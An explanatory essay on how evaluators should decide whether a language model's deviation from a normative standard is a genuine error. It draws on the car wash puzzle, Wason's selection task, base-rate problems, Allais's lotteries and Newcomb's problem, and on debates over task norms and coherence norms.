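# When an AI's departure from a normative model counts as an error

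## Deviation, error and four other explanations

Evaluators often judge an AI system's answer against a norm, or normative model, which is a standard that determines which answer or action is correct. Examples include classical logic, probability theory, and expected utility theory, which ranks options by the value of their possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A deviation is a mismatch between an output and what the norm prescribes. It is an error only if the AI system is at fault, which requires that the norm apply to the task and that no reasonable reading of the task support the output. Psychologists have argued for more than forty years about how to distinguish errors from other deviations in human reasoning, and evaluators of language models now face much the same argument.

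### One answer marked wrong

In February 2026 a puzzle spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 meters away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a blog post for the AI company Opper, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question once each, and 42 answered "walk". They gave much the same reasons, that the distance is short and walking saves fuel.

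A test with "drive" as its correct answer marks these answers wrong. The mark accurately records a deviation, but it doesn't show who erred. The model might have slipped once and would answer "drive" on the next try. It might have assumed the car was already at the wash (in one run, Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking over and then driving the car through). Or the tester might be at fault, as happened in a documented case with this same kind of question.

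*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of everyday questions. In one version, a hidden requirement rules out the tempting option, as with the car wash. In the other, a small change removes the requirement, so someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. The researchers had GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses whose correctness they already knew. The grader judged all 480 correctly when given only the question, the correct answer and the response. When the grading instructions also stated the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct responses to the altered questions as wrong. The grader was applying a requirement that no longer held, but the scores alone would have made this look like the models' error.

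### What a norm is for

Fischhoff (2010), in *Judgment and decision making*, divides the study of judgment into normative analysis, which identifies the best course of action given the decision maker's values; descriptive studies, which examine what people actually do in terms comparable to that analysis; and prescriptive interventions, which help people choose better. For the car wash, the normative answer is "drive" because the user wants a clean car, even if an evaluator cares more about emissions. The finding that 42 of 53 models answered "walk" is descriptive.

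A prescription is a procedure that brings a given answerer closer to the norm. Jo (2026) tested several on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The model answered correctly in none of 20 trials when given only the question, but in 85% of trials when also instructed to work through situation, task, action and result.

Normative and prescriptive models can differ. Most chess positions have a best move, but nobody can compute it in general, so "play the best move" is true but useless as advice. "Look a few moves ahead and then choose" is much better advice, although it is a worse definition of correct play. Falling short of a norm therefore doesn't by itself show that an answerer used a bad procedure. The norm is still useful for judging improvement. *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (Baron, 2012) sets out the standard view that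 the field's ultimate goal is to improve judgments, and that researchers can't tell whether a judgment has improved without a criterion of what a good one is.

Norms also differ in what they compare an answer with. Polonioli (2025), in *Moving LLM evaluation forward*, borrows a distinction between coherence and correspondence from earlier work on human judgment. Coherence norms compare answers with one another, while correspondence norms compare them with the world. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain is incoherent whatever the weather. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day through a drought is coherent but very inaccurate.

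In the car wash test, Perplexity's model Sonar gave incoherent answers. In its first run it answered "drive", on the grounds that producing the food to fuel a walker pollutes more than driving 50 meters, and the test scored this as correct. In ten further runs it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time. We can tell from a coherence norm that these answers can't all be right, even without knowing the right one, but not which answer to give up. To identify the wrong answer we need a correspondence norm, and the answer key (the list of answers that the evaluation scores as correct) must itself be right. According to Polonioli, most benchmarks for language models test correspondence and neglect coherence.

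### Four explanations besides faulty reasoning

The obvious explanation of a deviation is that the answerer reasons badly. Defenders of human rationality have offered four others.

The deviation may have been a lapse, a passing failure of attention or memory. A lapse doesn't recur in the same form when the same answerer repeats the task. Wunderlich asked each of 53 models the question ten times, and 33 never gave the correct answer, "drive", so their failures weren't lapses. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, so its wrong answers might be called lapses. The term seems harder to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right four times out of ten, because a lapse is a departure from what one usually does, and this model usually answered "walk".

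A resource limit is a stable shortage of computation, memory or output length that prevents a system from reaching the correct answer, so the failures it causes recur. The philosopher Stephen Stich thought it perverse to fault people for not using a strategy that would need a brain the size of a blimp, and some cognitive scientists explain particular human biases by resource limits. The entry on the foundations of rationality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes one such account, in which the mind approximates probability calculations by drawing samples, which would produce some of the mistakes that experimenters observe. A resource limit looks unlikely in the car wash case, because the inference takes one step and Jo got Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it in most trials by changing the prompt. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, since an instruction to work through the task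 first may also lead the model to write more before it answers, which would give it more computation.

Sometimes the answerer understood the task as the tester intended, but the tester scored it by the wrong norm. The grader that marked 95 correct answers wrong is a crude example. Expected utility theory provides a subtler one. Gigerenzer (2024) recalls in *The rationality wars* that Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its axioms, considered it normative only in "small worlds", where one knows all possible future states and all the consequences of one's actions. Savage thought it ridiculous to apply the theory outside them. If he was right, a tester uses the wrong norm when scoring a model's advice about launching a new product by whether it maximizes expected utility.

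The last possibility is that the answerer interpreted the task differently and gave a good answer to that version. The tester may then have the right norm for the question they meant to ask. Much of the dispute over the Linda problem, probably the most disputed puzzle in this literature, is about how people interpret the question. In the car wash problem, the models may have interpreted the question as saying the car was already at the wash. In one condition of Jo's experiment, a user profile gave the car's model, location and parking status, but accuracy rose from 0% to only 30%. A different interpretation therefore explains at most a minority of the wrong answers from the model tested.

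Who is at fault depends on which of the four explanations applies. With a lapse or a resource limit, the cause lies in the AI. The deviation is still an error, since the norm applied and the output was wrong on any reasonable reading, but it is no longer evidence of faulty reasoning. If the tester applied the wrong norm, the fault is entirely the tester's and the AI has made no error. If the AI construed the question differently from the tester, either may be at fault. The tester is to blame for wording that invites another reading, but if the AI reads a clear question perversely, the misreading is itself the error.

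### The quarrel over human irrationality

Roughly speaking, the two camps in the human debate differ in how readily they turn to these explanations. The Meliorists attribute most of the documented gaps between human answers and norms to systematic irrationality, and want to improve how people reason. Their evidence comes largely from the heuristics-and-biases program that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the 1970s, which catalogued mistakes such as giving too little weight to how common something is. The Panglossians, named after Voltaire's incurable optimist, hold that people are basically rational and that the gaps have other causes.

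Gigerenzer openly takes the second side. He complains that when human judgment and the norm disagreed, Tversky and Kahneman always blamed the mind and never the norm. He would rather judge a way of thinking by how well it works in the world (correspondence) than by its internal consistency (coherence), and by that standard many of the famous biases turn out to be useful. Part of the dispute is therefore over which standard should take priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* treats the disagreement as substantive and not merely rhetorical, but it also includes an argument that Gigerenzer's school can't do without coherence. One of the school's model shortcuts chooses between two options by consulting the most reliable cue first, then the next, until some cue separates them. That procedure needs a consistent ranking of the cues. If cue A outranks B and B outranks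 C, then A must outrank C, or the procedure has no clear starting point.

I think it is fair to add that the Panglossians have a selective habit of their own.

Critics have pointed out that norms are questioned when most people violate them and left alone when most people comply, though a norm could be wrong in either case. The dispute continues, and *Rationality wars* (Hortal, 2025) follows it through economics, psychology, public policy and philosophy.

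The more serious worry is that the four explanations are too easy to use. The psychologist Lance Rips warned that a determined skeptic can usually explain away any apparent logical mistake, and Philip Johnson-Laird saw no uncontroversial criterion for deciding when someone has violated logic. Kahneman compared the Panglossians to defense lawyers who offer one of several pleas: "temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, entrapment, or judicial mistakes". These correspond roughly to the lapse, the resource limit, the misleading question and the wrong norm. Since one of the four will always fit, finding one that fits is no evidence that it is the right explanation.

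Each of these explanations makes a prediction that can be tested, and until it passes such a test it is only a guess. If the deviation was a lapse, it should mostly disappear when the task is repeated. If it came from a resource limit, more time or space should fix it. If the task was misunderstood, clearer wording should change the answer. The claim that the norm itself is wrong is the hardest to test, because repeating the task can't show which standard is correct. One proposal is to see whether people come to accept the norm as they understand the problem better.

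### Why the charge matters for language models

None of this requires that a language model have a mind. The entry on rationality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats whether AI systems deserve credit for reasoning as largely a conceptual question, and whether their outputs obey logic or decision theory as an empirical one. Whichever question is being asked, the outputs need interpreting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) interprets them using the linguists' distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity is exercised on a particular occasion. A model trained only to continue text may fail a test about another person's false belief because it can't answer in the required format, even though it gives the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, as when the human participants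 get instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither.

Choosing the wrong explanation can lead to the wrong repair. If a developer mistakes a bad answer key for bad reasoning and trains the model to match the key, the model learns wrong answers. A developer who mistakes unused knowledge for missing knowledge will spend money teaching the model what it already knows. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tried to distinguish unused from missing knowledge with 1,145 tasks that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8% of the tasks, but the team selected tasks that make models fail, so this figure doesn't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. When asked again without the surrounding task, the models could often supply the fact they had seemed to lack, and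 better prompting closed much of the gap without retraining. The follow-up questions concerned answers in which a model had noticed the trap and gone along with the request anyway, so they tell us less about answers that never mention the trap.

Even a repair that raises the score may rest on the wrong charge. Li and colleagues measure what they call selectivity:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Here $p_A$ is how often a model picks the cautious option ("drive") when the hidden requirement applies, and $p_R$ is how often it picks that option when the requirement is gone. A model that always answers "drive" gets every ordinary car wash question right but has a selectivity of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had a $p_A$ of 1.00 and a $p_R$ of 0.18, for a selectivity of about 0.82. Human raters scored about 0.87, which is somewhat inflated because the same ratings had helped to select the questions. All ten models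 compared applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. The kind of question on which they still often missed the requirement was the car wash type, where some object has to be at the destination.

For many questions, then, it is wrong to say that the model overlooks hidden requirements. That diagnosis suggests having the model list the necessary conditions before answering. On an earlier and looser set of 500 prompts, doing so raised the share that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly ten times out of ten from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the whole gain came from prompts where the requirement was absent. Where it was present, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. A more forceful prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most salient resource was unavailable, did worse on the carefully matched pairs. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 still answered the ordinary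 questions about as well as before, but its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53.

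## Finding the norm that the task sets

Before saying that a model made an error, an evaluator has to name the norm it violated and show that the instructions set that norm. This is hard because logic, mathematics and statistics offer many norms, and almost any answer will satisfy one of them. Psychologists call the difficulty of choosing among them the arbitration problem. Dewey (2022), in *Arbitrating norms for reasoning tasks*, argues that it mostly goes away if we look for the norm in the wording of the task rather than in the mind of whoever answers it.

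### Task norms and cognitive norms

Dewey separates two kinds of norm. A task norm is a standard that the instructions set, regardless of who or what answers. A cognitive norm is a standard for how a particular kind of reasoner should use its abilities, given its goals and limits. The two are easy to mix up, and McHugh (2024) complains in *Norms of Reasoning* that people often conflate different types of norm for reasoning.

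A well-known puzzle shows the difference between the norm a task sets and a cognitive norm. Someone pays \$1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is a dollar more expensive than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Most people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because only that price satisfies both conditions. The correct answer is the same for a person, a language model or a piece of mathematical software. Under a cognitive norm, someone in a hurry might be right to go with the first plausible number, but 10 cents would still be the wrong answer to the puzzle.

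Dewey uses two tests to decide whether a norm is the task norm. Under the consistency test, an answer that satisfies the norm must also follow the instructions. Under the determinacy test, the norm and the information in the task must together single out a correct answer. The grader that kept enforcing a dropped requirement used a norm that failed the consistency test.

### Wason's four cards

The classic case is the selection task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and know that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They say which cards they must turn over to determine whether a rule is true: if a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other.

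In classical logic, only an A paired with a number other than 2 makes the rule false. The correct answer is therefore to turn the A and the 7, because either could be such a card. Turning the K or the 2 can't show that the rule is false, because the K has no A and the 2 fits the rule whatever letter is on its other side. About 10% of participants find the correct answer, according to Elqayam and Evans (2011) in *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*.

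Classical logic passes both tests, because it concerns whether the rule is true, which is what participants have to find out, and it gives them a single answer without further information. This assumes that the rule covers only the four cards on the table. If it covered a larger pack from which they were drawn, even turning over all four could not establish that it was true, so a careful tester would state that the rule applies only to these four cards.

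Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed a different norm, under which people should turn the cards with the highest expected information about the rule. Dewey argues that this norm fails both tests. It fails on consistency because the most informative card may leave open whether the rule is true, which is what participants have to determine. It fails on determinacy because expected information depends on four quantities that the task doesn't supply: how common A's are, how common 2's are, how probable the rule was beforehand, and how often it has exceptions (the error parameter). The task doesn't limit the number of cards either, so one also has to decide how much expected information makes a card worth turning. By choosing these values freely, one can justify any of the 16 possible selections.

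Dewey has to rewrite the task to make information gain its norm. Participants must maximize expected information minus the cost of turning. The instructions give a probability of 0.2 that a card has an A, 0.4 that a card has a 2, and 0.5 that the rule is true. They also set the error parameter at 0.1 and let participants turn only one card. The correct choice is then the A card.

We can check this. Suppose that either the rule holds with 10% exceptions or the letters and numbers are unrelated. At even odds, the uncertainty between these two hypotheses is 1 bit. The A card has a 2 on its back with probability 0.9 if the rule holds and 0.4 if it doesn't. Finding a 2 would raise the probability of the rule from 0.5 to about 0.69, and finding another number would lower it to about 0.14. The remaining uncertainty would be 0.890 bits in the first case, which has a probability of 0.65, and 0.592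 bits in the second, which has a probability of 0.35. The expected gain from turning the A is therefore

$$1 - (0.65 \times 0.890 + 0.35 \times 0.592) \approx 0.21 \text{ bits}$$

The table gives the same calculation for every card, first with Dewey's probabilities and then with a second set in which A's and 2's are common.

| Card turned | Gain in bits if P(A) = 0.2 and P(2) = 0.4 | Gain in bits if P(A) = 0.7 and P(2) = 0.8 |
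|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| K | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In the second case the best card is the 7. Wason's original task gives no probabilities, so by this norm it has no correct answer.

The two tests are independent. In a 2003 experiment, Oaksford and a colleague told participants the first two probabilities but still asked them about the truth of the rule. In Dewey's view, this partly fixed the determinacy problem but left the inconsistency unchanged.

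None of this counts against information gain as a cognitive norm, because researchers can estimate the missing probabilities from what people do. If people assume that A's and 2's are both fairly rare (0.22 and 0.27), Oaksford and Chater's model predicts that they will turn the A about 90% of the time and the 2 about 60% of the time. The model fits data from 34 studies well, though other researchers dispute it because it doesn't adequately explain all 16 patterns of choice. If it is right, someone who turns the A and the 2 is following a sensible habit for testing everyday claims but has still given the wrong answer to Wason's question. An evaluator can report the wrong answer without knowing what habit produced it.

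### When two norms pass both tests

Dewey's harder case is a choice between classical logic and trivalent logic, which adds a third value to true and false. In classical logic, "if p then q" and "not q" entail "not p", an inference called modus tollens. Some trivalent logics reject it. Dewey concludes that under such a logic the right choice is the A card alone, so two norms fit Wason's instructions and give different answers. She sees no further standard for choosing between the logics and doesn't think we need one. The task is underspecified, so the tester should pick a logic and specify it in the instructions. Few participants would know the term "classical logic", but Wason could have shown them examples of modus tollens and told them these were valid.

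The remedy is sound, but the example is doubtful. On the usual three-valued table, a conditional is still false when its first part is true and its second part is false, so a 7 with an A on its back would make the rule false. That is a reason to turn the 7, whether or not modus tollens is valid.

Elqayam and Evans discuss a puzzle that illustrates the point better. On an island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. An islander says, "I am a knave, and snow is black." Researchers generally assume that one false part makes the whole statement false, so the speaker must be a knave. But "I am a knave" is a version of the liar paradox, and most participants say that the case is indeterminate. In some many-valued logics, a sentence with a paradoxical part has no truth value, which would support the participants' answer. Elqayam and Evans see little reason to prefer one of these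 logics to another. By Dewey's standard, a tester can mark "indeterminate" as wrong only after telling participants how to treat paradoxical parts.

Researchers sometimes leave the norm open to see which one people adopt. Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues did this with two accounts of how probable "if A, then C" is. The first account equates it with the probability of C given A. The second lowers that value if A does not make C more likely. If C has a probability of 0.9 with or without A, the first account gives 0.9 and the second gives something lower. Participants read justifications by fictional players, some of whom used one account and some the other, and penalized the players whose justifications they thought inferior. Then they judged inferences that are valid on only one of the accounts. The researchers scored a judgment as correct if it agreed with the account that the participant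 had favored.

Dewey considers this task well designed because it has a determinate higher-level norm, which is to apply the same standard to yourself as to others. The experiment found an apparent error in one of the two groups, so people can fail even by a standard that they chose. An evaluator could use the same design with a language model by having it grade two justifications and then answer questions on which they conflict. But the task also has to specify the higher-level norm. The instructions didn't rule out holding yourself to a stricter standard than other people, which a participant might think fair. Dewey proposes telling participants that the same standard applies throughout.

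### Dropping norms or softening them

Elqayam and Evans would avoid these difficulties by dropping norms from the psychology of reasoning, a position known as descriptivism. They accept using logic or probability theory to describe what people compute, but reject the further claim that people ought to reason by the system in question. Linguists work in this way: a grammar of African American Vernacular English includes double negation because speakers use it, whether or not schoolteachers approve. How people actually reason can't by itself show how they ought to reason, though psychologists are tempted to use it to decide between competing systems. Elqayam and Evans find this mistake in Oaksford and Chater's work, which they summarize as arguing that people reason roughly as Bayesian probability requires, that this works well for them, and that Bayesian probability is therefore the right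 norm.

Dewey's task norms don't depend on such an inference, since the designer writes them into the instructions before anyone has answered. This seems right, but it meets only part of the objection. It establishes that "A and 7" is the correct answer to Wason's question without establishing that people who answer otherwise are irrational, which is the charge descriptivists most want to stop. An evaluator therefore needs a further argument, beyond the task norm, to call an incorrect answer irrational.

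Descriptivism is less of a threat to AI evaluation than to psychology, because Elqayam and Evans accept norms where the aim is to improve thinking, and most evaluators want to improve their models. *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011), a reply published alongside their article, argues that even pure description requires norms, because reasoning is a competence and competence is a normative concept. This argument is less convincing, since Elqayam and Evans say they use "competence" in the linguist's value-free sense.

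The psychologists Stupple and Ball defend a middle position called soft normativism. They would keep norms but take account of the context and the reasoner's knowledge, goals and limits when applying them. For example, a slow and careful judgment isn't rational if it comes too late to matter.

Dewey has several replies. One is that a task's designer can't yet know which goals and limits will shape the answers. That is a fair defense of Wason, but a weaker one of somebody testing language models in 2026, who can look up how earlier models went wrong. Another is that if we prefer soft norms because they agree better with what people do, we have no obvious reason to stop before the agreement is perfect and nobody ever makes an error. I don't think this is decisive either. Soft normativists can answer that they consider goals because goals matter, and that the better agreement is a side effect.

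Dewey's best reply is to the view that a norm binds people only if they have endorsed it. Endorsements can conflict, so we need a further norm to sort them out, which must itself be endorsed, and so on. The regress stops only if we give up norms or use one that nobody has endorsed. Checking for endorsement can also spoil the test, because asking people whether they will follow the rules of algebra primes them to do so.

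Much of the remaining disagreement is about whose goals count. If the person setting a task wants a rough estimate within ten seconds, they can put that in the instructions, and it becomes part of the task norm. The answerer's own habits and limits aren't part of that norm, so they may explain a wrong answer, and perhaps excuse it, but they don't make it right.

### Whether coherence norms bind language models

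The norms a task sets don't cover every possible fault. For example, Perplexity's Sonar answered the car wash question inconsistently from run to run, but no instruction required its answers to agree. If that inconsistency is a fault, the norm it violates must come from somewhere other than the task.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) asks whether coherence norms apply to language models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational, since the norms of rationality don't apply to it. To count as irrational, a model would need beliefs, and Hofweber and colleagues hold that being defective if false is essential to a belief. If you aren't a head chef, believing that you are one is defective, but imagining it isn't. They grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask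 whether truth is the standard for those states.

The first problem is that the training data contradicts itself. Developers initially train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. A model that learned this text well would reproduce its contradictions, so it is unclear why the model should be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues agree that coherence norms don't generally apply to a model with only this training. But developers usually train models further, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and raters can reward truthfulness. The model's internal states then acquire the function of being true. Since contradictory beliefs can't all be true, the norm of consistency comes with that function. Training on text selected for its truth, or connecting the model to a camera, could have the same effect.

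Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this argument. Raters reward what they believe to be true, so training may steer the model toward their beliefs rather than the truth. They note that similar worries arise about human perception, which might connect us only to how things appear.

The second problem is about degrees of belief, or credences. Probability theory requires that your credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to claims, so it isn't obvious that it has credences. The proposed solution is to ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and compare how likely it is to assent and to dissent:

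$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes, and $ds(p)$ is the total for saying no. If a model gives 0.60 to assent, 0.15 to dissent and 0.25 to evasions such as "As an AI, I can't comment", its credence is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. The formula leaves out the evasions because they don't bear on the model's credence in the claim. It relies only on the model's answers, so it would fail for a model that could lie.

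Even if models have credences, it takes a further argument to show that these should be coherent, meaning that they obey probability theory. Hofweber and colleagues rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce, which uses the Brier score, the sum of the squared distances between credences and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and also 0.6 in its negation. Whichever is true, the score is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.50$. Lower is better, so the incoherent credences are less accurate in both cases. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the truth is. A model that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent.

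Hofweber and colleagues hold that Bayes' rule, the norm for revising credences in light of new evidence, doesn't yet apply to language models because it is unclear what would count as evidence for one. This argument looks less persuasive now that models routinely search the web and read the results before they answer. In any case, a tester can put the evidence in the prompt and ask what probability follows from it. Bayes' rule is then a task norm if the prompt supplies the necessary figures.

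It is also hard to tell when a model has violated a coherence norm. Two inconsistent answers may be a failure of rationality, or they may result from learning successfully from inconsistent text. To distinguish these possibilities, Hofweber and colleagues trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they controlled. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was. They take this largely as a sign that rational norms have some effect, but it fits at least as well with the simpler view that the model was learning its data.

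An evaluator can identify many errors without settling any of this. The task norm for a factual question is to give the true answer, so if a model's answers to two such questions contradict each other, at least one is incorrect, whether or not the model believes anything. Likewise, if a task rewards accurate probabilities, Joyce's result shows that incoherent ones are needlessly inaccurate. The evaluator needs Hofweber and colleagues' argument only to make the stronger charge that the model is irrational.

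### Norms of rationality as social norms

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) raise a different doubt, about where such norms get their authority. Their theory models a person as something like a language model that completes patterns. People act, in effect, by working out what someone like them usually does in that kind of situation. A norm, on this theory, is behavior that a community encourages or discourages by convention. Maximizing expected utility is a norm among economists because journals reject papers that violate it. Other communities have other standards. Expert Hadza bow makers make effective hunting bows without knowing some of the design trade-offs, and many justify their choices by saying that this is the Hadza way.

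If rationality varies like this, it seems reasonable to expect an evaluator who calls a model irrational to say by which community's standard. But Leibo and colleagues also propose that an action is rational if it is a probable completion given the context and the norms active in it, and this definition may count too few answers as errors. If a model nearly always answers "walk" to the car wash question, that answer is a very probable completion. Whether it is rational would then depend on which norms we count as active.

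Their own treatment of the bat and ball suggests a solution. They describe "10 cents" as a fast, high-probability answer but still call it incorrect. Their standard is algebra, which the puzzle's wording sets. Algebra may well have spread because teachers rewarded it, but that doesn't change the correct answer. In *Normativity in social accounts of reasoning*, Kalis (2022) makes the related point that reasoning in general can be a social tool and still aim at getting things right.

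## Choosing between rival norms

We can tell which norm applies to the bat-and-ball puzzle by reading the instructions closely. This helps much less when the experts who would decide the correct answer disagree. Sometimes they accept the same rule but disagree about the numbers to put into it, and sometimes they disagree about the rule.

### Two problems about base rates

A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a court finds that in the same conditions the witness names each color correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Blue?

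The standard answer comes from Bayes' rule. Out of 100 cabs, 15 are Blue, and the witness would call 12 of them Blue. The other 85 are Green, and the witness would mistakenly call 17 of those Blue. So the witness is right in 12 cases out of 29:

$$P(\text{Blue} \mid \text{witness says Blue}) = \frac{0.15 \times 0.80}{0.15 \times 0.80 + 0.85 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.12}{0.29} \approx 0.41$$

Many people answer 80%, which is just the witness's accuracy. They ignore the base rate, the proportion of cabs that are Blue.

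Most objections to the standard answer accept Bayes' rule but question its inputs. The mix of colors in the city's fleet doesn't cause accidents, so anyone who uses it has to argue that it is relevant. The mix among cabs that have accidents like this one matters instead, and those cabs are a different reference class (the group from which we take the base rate). If the Blue company owns 15% of the cabs but has half of the night-time accidents, the correct answer is 80%. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that in such problems Kahneman and Tversky, rather than their participants, had committed the fallacy. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum questioned the other input, the witness's accuracy. A witness who knows that most cabs are Green may lean toward "Green" in doubtful cases, so error rates measured in a court's test may not apply to what the witness saw on the street.

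These objections show that 0.41 isn't the only defensible answer. They do little to justify an answer of 80% from someone who hasn't considered accident rates, since that answer is right only if the fleet figures are irrelevant. A tester can avoid the dispute by writing that 85% of the cabs *in night-time accidents* are Green.

In a related problem, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of the people who don't have it. A randomly chosen person tests positive, and we know nothing else about them. Among 1,000 people there would be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the probability that this person has the disease is just under 2%. Psychologists usually discuss this problem together with the cab problem, but the objection about reference classes is much weaker here, because the person is chosen at random from the group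 that the base rate describes.

### Allais's lotteries

The economist Maurice Allais attacked the independence axiom of expected utility theory itself, which roughly requires that a component shared by two options not affect the preference between them. *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks* (2026) uses the first of his two choices, between 1 for certain and a gamble with a 0.89 chance of 1, a 0.10 chance of 5 and a 0.01 chance of nothing. We can picture both choices as lotteries with 100 tickets and prizes in millions.

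| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First choice, risky | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Second choice, safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people take the safe option first and the risky option second. But within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option one picks, and once we cross out that column the two choices are identical. No assignment of utilities fits the popular pattern. Preferring the safe option in the first choice implies that

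$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and preferring the risky option in the second implies the reverse.

Savage himself made this pair of choices when Allais put the problem to him in Paris in 1952. On reflection he decided he had made a mistake and changed his answer, but Allais thought the original choices needed no correction.

One defense of the typical Allais choices appeals to regret. Drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain million is worse than drawing it when you would probably have won nothing anyway. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) makes this precise for a closely related problem. Typical choices violate independence if an outcome is only the money received, but not if it also includes what the person would have received by choosing otherwise. But we can reconcile any choices with independence by describing outcomes finely enough,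 so this defense needs some limit on what may count as part of an outcome. Regret seems a fair thing to include, since people care about it.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) describes a different defense by Levi, who dropped the assumption that a person can always rank any two options. On his account, the popular choices don't violate independence. We can't tell from the choices alone which assumption of the standard theory has failed.

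Researchers often score language models against one of the rival norms. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) evaluates models on four axioms of expected utility, including independence, so a model that chose as Allais recommends would lose marks. Readers also need to check which axiom a low score refers to. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change one's preference between the first two. Despite its name, this axiom is different from the independence axiom that Allais disputed.

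### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains \$1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put \$1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the option that would be the best news. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of \$990,000, while taking both has an expected value of \$11,000. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of your choice matter. The money is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both gets you \$1,000 more either way. Professional philosophers are divided. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a blog post from early 2026, cites a survey in which about 39% favored taking both boxes, the most common answer.

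Decision theorists who write tests mostly don't score a model's choice between rival norms. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions in 2024 about problems where these norms disagree. The current version, DTBench, has 537 questions, according to the research organization Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, for example about what a given theory implies. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and don't count toward accuracy. The two groups can be hard to separate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives a sample attitude question in which one gene causes both heart attacks and late waking, and the model has to say whether waking up late causes heart attacks. The correct answer to that question seems to be no.

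A model can make a clear mistake even on a problem whose correct answer is disputed. In the blog post's informal test, all seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4, took one box. The models were then asked whether they would change their answer if the closed box held at most \$1,001. With a 99% reliable predictor, one box is now worth about \$991 on average and both together about \$1,010, so evidential theory agrees with causal theory that you should take both. One box is better on the evidential view only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched. Grok calculated roughly \$990 and \$1,010 and still took one box. The post calls this more principled than switching, but evidential theory has no principle of always taking one box, and by Grok's own figures its answer was wrong on both theories.

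The list of rival norms may also be too short. The author gave the models a problem in which a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking is harmless. Causal theory recommends smoking, and simple versions of evidential theory recommend against it. All six models that answered said they would smoke. They had been evidential about the boxes and were causal about smoking, which a scorer considering only those two theories would call inconsistent. Functional decision theory, however, recommends both choices. On that theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of your own decision procedure. The predictor's forecast depends on that procedure, because the predictor has modeled it, but whether you have the gene does not.

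### Understanding as evidence for a norm

In 1974 Tversky and the psychologist Paul Slovic suggested using evidence to arbitrate such disputes. Under their approach, known as the understanding/acceptance principle, a norm gains support if people accept it more readily as they come to understand the problem better, and loses support if they don't. In the first case, people's earlier departures from the norm were probably misunderstandings.

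Slovic and Tversky had 29 people make the two choices in Allais's problem, showed each person an argument for the position they hadn't taken, and let them choose again. The arguments didn't move people toward the independence axiom, and violating it remained the most common pattern.

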